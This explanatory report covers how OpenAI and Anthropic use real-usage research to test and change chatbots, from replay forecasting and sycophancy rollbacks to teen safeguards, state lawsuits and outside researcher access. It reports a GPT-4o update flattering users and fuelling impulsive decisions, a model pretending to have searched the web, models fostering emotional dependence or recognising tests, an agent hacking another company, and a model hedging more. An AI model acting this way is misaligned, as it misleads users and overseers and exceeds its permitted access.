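OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests in October 2025. In the system card for GPT-5.1, the next major version, it confirmed that both were now part of its safety review before a release. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, it added tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model. These tests may be the most lasting effect of the company's research on distressed users, since OpenAI now checks each new model for the same problems. Progress in the product has been less even. In May 2026 OpenAI described work on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but so far it covered only self-harm and harm to others.

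Hard tests are good at exposing faults but poor at predicting how often those faults will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared OpenAI's hard tests with a method that replays real chats. Suppose Marta had asked ChatGPT for her letter to the landlord and then for a warmer tone. OpenAI could cut the conversation off after her second request and have an unreleased model write the next reply. It does this with a large random sample of recent conversations and counts the bad replies to forecast how common they will be after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI counts bad replies in real traffic the same way to check the forecast.

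The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and could compare the two methods, hard tests and replay, on nine of them, all types of banned content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these nine rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard tests predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of the 13 cases, about as often as chance would, while replay did so in 12.

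Replay also avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the traditional tests as tests but flagged only about 5 per cent of the replayed conversations, the same share as of real ones.

For GPT-5.4, Replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, and they were better mainly when a rate changed a lot. Replay also badly underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator and pretend to have searched for the answer. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product.

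The researchers also tracked emotional reliance, which was not among the nine categories in the comparison. GPT-5.2 Thinking encouraged harmful dependence in 12.6 of every 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did so in 32.1. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 10.6, a slight fall. OpenAI had found the two models generally on par on the hard tests.

The lower rate rests on only about 25 cases, but a rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It could partly reflect a change in who was using the models or what they talked about. The figures are also for the slower "Thinking" models, while the October update was for ChatGPT's default model, so they can't show whether the October gains lasted. They do show that a problem can grow from one model to the next with little sign of it in the standard tests.

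OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the company has used insights from replay to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform mitigations and deployment decisions. It gives no example of a mitigation and doesn't describe what changed.

Real use can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes having a reasoning model study how users respond, to detect when the chatbot has done something wrong and work out what. For example, a user who writes "that file doesn't exist" may have caught ChatGPT inventing a source.

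Anthropic also uses real conversations to write tests. When it studied which tasks Claude Mythos Preview preferred, it generated 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks with the help of clusters from the tool that Tamkin and colleagues introduced. After the personal guidance study, it planned new tests for subjects in which bad advice could do serious harm, such as law, parenting, health and finance. Some users had told Claude that they were asking it because they couldn't find or afford a professional.

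### The values that Claude expresses

Not all of this research has led to retraining. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied which values Claude expresses in real conversations. In its summary of the work, Anthropic asked, "Did all our training actually work?" That question seems to call for some follow-up.

The researchers started with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make judgements rather than rely mainly on facts. Claude then listed the values in each reply, counting any consideration about what matters that seemed to guide it. For example, if someone complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, it is expressing "personal agency". Claude found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9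 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent).

To find out which values went with which subjects, the researchers compared the number of conversations that combined the two with the number expected by chance. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are about relationships, and that Claude expresses "healthy boundaries" in 1,000. If the two were unrelated, about 10 conversations would have both. If 30 do, the adjusted residual, a measure of how surprising the difference is, comes to

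(30 − 10) / √(10 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 6.4

The researchers required at least 4.33, a strict threshold, because they were making many comparisons. They found that "healthy boundaries" was linked to relationship advice and "historical accuracy" to discussions of controversial events.

The results broadly matched Anthropic's aim of making Claude helpful, honest and harmless. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when people wanted harmful or unethical content. This doesn't prove that the training worked, because the study had no version of Claude without the training for comparison. The researchers also accept that Claude, which labelled the values, may be inclined to find helpfulness.

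The only follow-up the paper describes concerns rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality". These pointed to possible jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), which the researchers reported to Anthropic's safety teams. They also found that when Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user in 20.1 per cent of cases, but they left open whether this was appropriate or sycophantic. Several of them later worked on the personal guidance study, but Anthropic doesn't present that study as a result of this one.

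In July 2026 a second study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, reduced the long list of values to four scales, such as warmth versus rigour. Together, the scales captured 15 per cent of the variation between conversations. The researchers used them to compare three models in 20 languages.

Opus 4.7, one of the models trained on the invented relationship conversations, leaned furthest towards caution, at 0.24 standard deviations above the study average. If the scores follow a bell curve, its average conversation was more cautious than about 59 per cent of those in the study. It was also more likely than the other two models to challenge false assumptions and criticise users' work candidly, which fits the fall in sycophancy. Users have commented, however, that it hedges more than other models. The same training may have reduced flattery and increased hedging, but nobody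 has traced either change to a particular training decision.

Claude also leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan in different languages could therefore get different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic doesn't know what in the training data causes these differences, or how much it should correct them. Its planned future work includes tracing them to their source, steering Claude's values and adding value profiles to its tests. Fifteen months after the first study, Anthropic could measure Claude's values more precisely but had not reported using the measurements to change them.

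### A new job description

Job advertisements for Anthropic's Societal Impacts team show how the team's purpose has changed. In a version of the *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* advertisement from around April 2024, Anthropic sought people to find new ways to measure its systems and discuss the results in research publications and policy campaigns.

In a job advert posted on 6 March, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), Anthropic sought researchers to "close the loop between observing Claude's behavior and improving it at the model level". They would study real use, test the quality of Claude's advice in high-stakes situations, and work with the staff who fine-tune Claude to turn findings into improvements. Anthropic also wanted people who could write up their results well even when they were "null or unexpected".

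The advertisement shows only what Anthropic hoped to do. Three months earlier, most of the team had told Field that they wanted the company to make more use of their findings. But the personal guidance study came out only eight weeks after the advertisement, so some of the team were probably already doing this work before any new recruits arrived.

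## Have the findings changed what is released, and on what terms?

Studies of real use have most clearly changed who can keep using a model. Anthropic bans accounts that its staff find through Anthropic Insights, and a spam network that Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024 shows why the tool helps. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

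The tool led staff to two more schemes. In one, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but it banned these because they were acting together. In the other, several high-traffic accounts were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic Insights groups conversations by meaning, so it found some abuse that software searching for matching text would have missed.

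Anthropic also looks for problems at risky times, such as product launches and elections. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, and it ran the tool on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Staff used the results to adjust their safeguards and act against some accounts. Before the US elections that year, much of the political use they found was harmless, such as explaining how the system of government works. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

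The third use was to check the company's safety classifiers. For each cluster, the researchers compared the share of chats the classifiers had flagged with Claude's own rating of how worrying the chats were. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements pointed to mistakes. The classifiers flagged too many chats about choosing a profile picture and about network programming, as they had with CVs and Dungeons & Dragons, and too few requests to translate sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 per cent of the chats in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31 per cent in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused some of the requests the classifiers missed.

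This kind of enforcement won't find a person planning something terrible alone, because the tool needs many similar conversations to form a cluster.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI used data from real users to decide whether to release an update of GPT-4o, and the data led it to the wrong decision. It released the update to ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people and also fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

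Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. But some experienced staff who had chatted with the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these doubts and went ahead with the launch.

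OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and had published a study with MIT a month earlier, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users like agreement.

User feedback probably contributed to the problem too. In this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that reward the model in training. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

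Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Marta Oduya, the invented baker, asks whether to open a second shop a week after the flood. A candid reply scores 0.9 on the main measure and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9:

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.76 |

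Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely, so at a weight of 30 per cent the model learns to flatter. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it actually used. It also suspects that other changes in the same update added to the effect, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

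OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, could block a launch even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or testers' opinions. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said it would announce small updates, having barely mentioned this one. These are real concessions, but OpenAI set no numerical limit for sycophancy, so outsiders can't easily tell when the rule should have stopped a launch.

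### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI announced a second removal in January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February, though developers could still use the model through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the replacement cold.

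OpenAI (2026) gave its reasons in the January notice. Some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and liked GPT-4o's warmth. Their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. With those settings in place, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage understates the model's use among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice.

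Users' attachment to GPT-4o therefore kept it available for about six more months and influenced the design of its successors. OpenAI's own research gave it a reason to retire the model sooner. In October 2025 its clinicians had rated the updated GPT-5 well ahead of GPT-4o in conversations with people in distress, but GPT-4o stayed on sale for another three and a half months. By then OpenAI was sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, which may have protected some of the people still using GPT-4o. Taking a chatbot away from someone who depends on it can also hurt them, so a slow retirement could be kinder. But in its January notice, OpenAI justified the timing by the new features and low usage, and didn't mention the clinicians' results.

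### Adult mode

ChatGPT's "adult mode" is probably the closest any wellbeing concern has come to stopping a launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

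OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan for an adult mode, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the age-checking system mistook minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases. ChatGPT had 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them could have gained access.

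But no usage study had found that erotic chat harms people. OpenAI stopped because it didn't know, and it wanted research on the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported. This was unusually cautious for a company whose users were asking for the product. Caution may not have been the only motive, because OpenAI also closed its video app Sora that week and was evidently cutting back. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

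Withholding adult mode affected only one feature, and the underlying model stayed on sale. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer holding back a whole model because of its research findings on loneliness, reliance or jobs.

### What the safety frameworks count

One reason is that the companies' formal safety frameworks, which say when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection, are about catastrophes. In 2025, Anthropic's framework set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, and OpenAI's tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first version of its framework had also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in 2025, while Google DeepMind added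 a threshold for harmful manipulation. Of these categories, harmful manipulation is the closest to the subjects of usage research, but its threshold still depends on what a model can do, not on what has happened to its users.

Developers could base a release threshold on usage. If OpenAI had refused to release any model that encouraged harmful dependence in more than 20 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 Thinking would have passed on its replay forecast of 10.6 but exceeded the limit in use, with an actual rate of 32.1. Such a rule would therefore have to include a plan for repairing or withdrawing a model already in use, as OpenAI did with the April update.

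Misuse and security have repeatedly held models back:

| Decision in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners for defensive security work | Large increase in capabilities |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, with extra safeguards | Risk of hacking and biological misuse |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough |
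| Anthropic limits one model's use by its own staff | More testing, monitoring and controls needed |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Security of the model's weights; quality of its alignment |

The first reason comes from the system card reporting Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, and the second from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The last three decisions come from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model as the dangers that justify slowing down. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company's finding that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had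 used real conversations to check such classifiers in 2024, so research on use may have contributed to that judgement.

These delays set the company back less than they might appear to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei, however, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

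It can be reasonable for a company to block a release over hacking and not over loneliness. One successful attack on a power grid could do enormous damage before anyone could update the model, whereas reliance builds up over months, which gives the company time to retrain it. This holds only if the company retrains the model promptly, even when the users it is trying to protect prefer the old version and are paying for it.

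### A different ChatGPT for teenagers

Developers have been more willing to change the terms for children than for everyone else. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including an option for parents to block access during certain hours. By January 2026 it had introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18 in most markets, and on 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which became the default for users it identifies as 13 to 17.

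The teen version of ChatGPT has tighter limits on content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sex. During set study hours, it guides students towards an answer instead of supplying one. OpenAI now also warns parents with linked accounts about signs of an eating disorder, though parents can't read the chats. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't let the teen version suggest that it has feelings for the user.

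Elgan calls the launch an admission that OpenAI knows which features do harm and leaves them on for adults because they make money. The point about feelings is strong, since OpenAI's own 2025 study counted ChatGPT's use of pet names as a sign of emotional conversation. However, societies routinely let adults take risks that they forbid to children, and OpenAI appeals to this principle when it promises to treat adults like adults. But an adult in the middle of a delusion isn't choosing risks freely, and OpenAI's October 2025 update was meant partly to help such adults.

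Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described guardrails that didn't work as promised. The group asked OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe version for teenagers. The age check is a separate weakness. If it still mistakes 12 in every 100 minors for adults, those 12 get the ordinary ChatGPT instead of the teen version.

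It's hard to know how much usage research influenced any of this. OpenAI leaves minors out of its public usage data, and by August it was facing lawsuits from private parties and the state of Florida.

### Advertising

In February 2026 OpenAI also changed the terms for adults by putting advertisements in ChatGPT's free plan and in Go, one of its paid plans. The change came days before GPT-4o's retirement, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). Zoë Hitzig resigned over the decision.

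Usage research could test one of the main fears about advertising, that a company paid by advertisers will let people become more dependent on its chatbot. OpenAI could show advertisements to a random half of its free users and run its reliance classifiers on both halves for a year. Comparing the free plan with an expensive one would be much weaker evidence, because people who pay for ChatGPT differ from those who don't. The experiment would detect only differences in behavior between the two halves, so it would miss the effect of a decision to make the model more engaging for everyone.

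### Eight states go to court

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection law. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and then abused that trust. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice, coached people to kill themselves and helped users plan violent attacks. Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety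 testing and of creating AI agents that hacked into other companies. No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said no system can be perfect, pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and teen safeguards, and promised to add more with the help of experts. It wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". On the agents, it said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident, in which one of its agents hacked into another AI company.

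The timing of the incidents may matter in court. Fortune points out that all the incidents in the suits may predate the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August. The states answer that it's far from clear the current version is any less dangerous, and the Common Sense Media tests, published a week before the suits, give them some support.

The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Similar suits led Meta to agree in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, in a settlement with nearly every state. Eight states have less leverage, though others could join.

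The suits could also affect usage research itself. The states argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the harms, and OpenAI will struggle to claim it had no idea, because it has published an estimate of how many users show heightened attachment to its chatbot. Its lawyers might advise it to act on such findings sooner, or to stop doing the research. A court could prevent it from stopping by ordering it to continue the research as one of the safeguards.

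## Can outsiders check the results or ask their own questions?

Even if a court ordered OpenAI to keep studying its users, the company would still write the questions and control the conversation data. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a computer science PhD candidate at Stanford, on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Anthropic partly addressed this complaint in 2026 by letting three outside groups use its data to study their own questions.

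### Anthropic's pilot

The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic chose them for expertise it lacked, but also because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the rough edges of a pilot. Work began in February, and each study went through the same steps:

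1. The group wrote its questions, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped to phrase them so that Anthropic Insights could run them.
2. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public, so the group could compare Claude's answers with the chats and revise its questions.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final version.
4. Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford got Claude.ai conversations, and METR got sessions with Claude Code.
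5. Anthropic staff read every cluster, withheld or edited some, and sent the group the rest. No outsider saw a conversation.
6. The group had about 60 days to analyse the results and write them up.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. They left the groups free to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. A company could stretch the accuracy ground most easily, since it can call almost any unwelcome result inaccurate. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the drafts, but says they concerned descriptions of how its tool works.

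Its staff withheld or edited only a small part of the results:

| Group | Share of clusters affected | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it kept most clusters that showed people breaking its rules and removed those describing how people got round its safeguards. It told the groups its reasons each time. The Oxford figures exclude the question whose results Anthropic removed entirely because the wording was suspect. Removing them may well have been right, but Anthropic could have published them with a warning and let other researchers judge.

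### Why nobody outside could see the mistake

WildChat comes from two free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, hosted on Hugging Face. Its chats are more casual than Claude's, so a question that works well on WildChat can fail on Claude's traffic.

Suppose a researcher uses Claude to rate how absorbed users are. On WildChat, people who write long replies are often deep in a story, so Claude can reasonably treat length as a sign of absorption. On Claude.ai, a programmer may paste in pages of error messages while bored and annoyed. If Claude rates that person as absorbed too, the researcher sees only a category called "highly absorbed" with a plausible percentage, which doesn't reveal the mistake.

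The outside groups couldn't keep rewording and rerunning a question the way Anthropic's own researchers do, because each new run would have needed another privacy review.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) could do little testing for *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford group's finished paper. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. At first the labels matched 56 per cent of the time, so the researchers rewrote the questions until Claude got all ten right. But a classifier that is right only 80 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of a perfect score on ten conversations, and rewriting a question to fit those same ten makes a perfect score more likely. A further run on 10,000 WildChat conversations checked whether the answers were spread across the categories, not whether they were correct. The researchers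 accept that they couldn't validate their labels on Claude data. They expect a small number of errors, which seems optimistic.

### What the groups found

The Stanford researchers had Claude rate how much was at stake in each task people brought to it, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it could do. A client email that needs careful wording would count as "consequential", and a contract with legal liability as "high-stakes". About 56 per cent of tasks fell into one of those two categories, and legal and financial guidance ranked highest.

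Anthropic said that over half of Claude conversations involve consequential work, but its figure of 56 per cent leaves out the 34 per cent of conversations that contained no task to rate. The share of all conversations is 0.56 × 0.66, or about 37 per cent. Similarly, the paper's abstract says that Claude actively teaches in 67 per cent of conversations, but that figure leaves out people who weren't trying to learn anything, and the share falls to 47 per cent when they are included.

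The most useful finding from Shao and colleagues is that the person led and Claude assisted in 72 per cent of conversations, while Claude worked with little or no human input in 18 per cent. Anthropic's Economic Index had classified 45 per cent of Claude.ai conversations as automation in November 2025. Habits may have changed in between, but different definitions probably explain more of the gap. The Index classifies conversations by whether the user hands the task over or works through it with Claude, while the Stanford scale measures how far the person drives the conversation. A programmer who keeps pasting in error messages until Claude's code works might count as automating the task on the Index but as leading it on the Stanford scale. Researchers with a different idea of what matters at work found less than half as much automation in the same product, which is a good argument for letting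 outsiders choose the questions.

People also took more care as the stakes rose, up to a point. They used Claude's output unchanged in 21 per cent of trivial tasks and 13 per cent of high-stakes ones. But in high-stakes tasks they reworked it less often than in consequential ones (52 against 60 per cent), and more often just asked Claude to explain it. The researchers interpret this as close scrutiny when reporting the result, but as a possible weakening of human oversight when discussing its implications. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out which interpretation is right.

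About half of the conversations contained "friction", which the researchers defined broadly as anything that slowed the user down. Claude was the cause in 39 per cent of these cases, for example because it couldn't do something or made something up. The user was the cause in 19 per cent, usually because of a vague request. In the other 42 per cent, the user's request was vague and Claude made things worse by misreading it. Claude therefore contributed to the friction in about four fifths of cases. Anthropic's summary mentions that friction is often productive, but not who caused it. Claude rated outcomes as productive most often when users challenged its reasoning, in 81.5 per cent of those cases.

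In early December, Anthropic's website still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished. In the Oxford group's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed. A friendly user may draw friendlier replies, so this doesn't show that warmth cheers people up. Claude rated both sides of each conversation, so its impression of one side may have influenced its rating of the other. The group also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related in much the same way as in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

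METR is measuring how much time coding agents save. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) defines the measure as the estimated time a task would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If Claude judges that a job would have taken six hours by hand and the programmer spent two, the factor is three. Anthropic chose METR's sample from the period before and after a model release, and the early results suggest that newer models save more time. The measure can overstate the savings because people attempt different things with a better model. Someone who would never have built a program by hand hasn't saved the twenty hours it would have taken.

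None of the groups set out to repeat one of Anthropic's published studies. METR's project comes closest because it overlaps with the company's research on coding, and Anthropic says it will track whether the conclusions agree. The company released the grouped results of all three projects, so anyone can check the researchers' arithmetic, but not Claude's labels. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive. It has invited other researchers to register their interest but hasn't decided how far it can expand the pilot.

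### The AI Observatory

Reuel and Shayne Longpre, a recent PhD graduate of the MIT Media Lab, lead a project that works without the companies. Their AI Observatory combines seven existing datasets, with 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. The team labelled the conversations with 145 features, such as topic, style and sensitive content, and published the labels but not the conversations.

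The researchers applied the filter that Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations for its Economic Index, and it removed 48 per cent of their collection. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a digest of recent research, lists what was more common in the removed chats:

| Content | Removed chats | "Anthropic's analysis" |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
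| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

The last column presumably refers to the chats that the filter keeps, though the digest doesn't make this clear.

Anthropic replied that its reports are built around its research teams' questions. That is a fair defence of the Index, which is about the economy, and the company has studied companionship and delusions separately. The 48 per cent is better understood as a reason not to treat the Index as a picture of all AI use.

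The sexual content is harder to reconcile with company figures. If 16.7 per cent of the removed chats contained sexual content, so did at least 8 per cent of the whole collection. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional support put romantic and sexual roleplay at under 0.1 per cent of Claude conversations. Roleplay is a narrower category, and Claude discourages it, but the people who contribute to public datasets must also differ from Claude's customers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which uses WildChat, criticises recent company reports for not mentioning erotic content. Some of Anthropic's publications do mention it, but the big reports on general use contain little about it.

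The Observatory can also compare companies, which no single company's report can do. Conversations with Anthropic's models involved more coding, those with Gemini more roleplay and socialising, and those with ChatGPT more homework. People used Grok, xAI's chatbot, heavily for news and politics, and misinformation was concentrated there.

In WildChat, conversations grew longer between 2023 and 2025 and contained more small talk, which the researchers take as a sign of growing companionship. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* gives a reason for caution about that trend, because it reports huge spikes in WildChat's later data from automated requests that reused the same template for jobs like translation. Its main analysis therefore stops before September 2024. The templates contain no small talk, so they wouldn't have produced this result, but they show how quickly the mix of people and programs using a free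 public chatbot can change.

The Observatory is also limited by its size. If cases with severe potential for distorted beliefs were as common there as in Anthropic's disempowerment study, it would hold about 19 of them, or fewer than one for every two models.

### Asking users for their chats

Researchers can also get conversations directly from users. The largest such project is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share a year of their ChatGPT conversations. The team has analysed 3.4 million of them, up to June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten, and its share peaked at one in eight at around 5 or 6 a.m. Anthropic found that requests for advice on sleep peak at about the same hour.

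A panel can follow the same people over time, which Anthropic's privacy design makes difficult. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 Americans whom a company called Measure Protocol recruited and paid. They had typed more than 1.1 million prompts, an average of over 400 each. WildChat is nearly useless for this because, after cleaning, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* had only about 1.4 conversations per IP address, and an address isn't always one person.

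Volunteers choose what to reveal, and people with something embarrassing in their history may not volunteer at all. Payment helps recruit people who wouldn't otherwise bother, but it probably attracts those with less to hide.

Other researchers collect chats that users have published through a "share" link. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered 142,808 of them from five platforms, but only 946 came from Claude. People usually share a chat because it is funny, useful or shocking, so these collections contain few dull ones. *sharetrawl* (2026), which extends ShareChat to 244,484 conversations, notes that public datasets tend to lag live use by six to twelve months and often leave out harmful replies, which safety researchers most need to see.

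It is also doubtful that someone who sends a colleague a link to a chat has agreed to appear in a dataset. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186* records reports that search engines indexed more than 100,000 shared chats, some containing passwords for software services, personal details or business secrets. WildChat's users, by contrast, agreed to share their conversations.

Web traffic data raises fewer privacy problems but gives much less information. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published by the OECD, counts monthly visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. Outsiders can use these counts to check a company's claims about its growth, but not its claims about what people do on the site.

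### Does any law compel access?

European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, which they can then share with researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used 825,000 ChatGPT interactions that 300 people obtained this way and donated. The company can't choose who takes part or which chats to leave out, but because the right belongs to the user, researchers have to persuade each person to take part.

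The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Approved researchers can ask a national regulator to make such a company hand over internal data for research on systemic risks, which include harm to children and to mental health. The company can object that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

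Whether this helps anyone study ChatGPT depends on ChatGPT's legal status. In late 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold, and the Commission was considering whether to designate it. A designation that covered only search might not extend to conversations that involve no search, such as one about loneliness.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and it lets the Commission demand information from them. But the Act gives outside researchers no right to usage data, so they would have to rely on what the Commission chose to ask for and publish.

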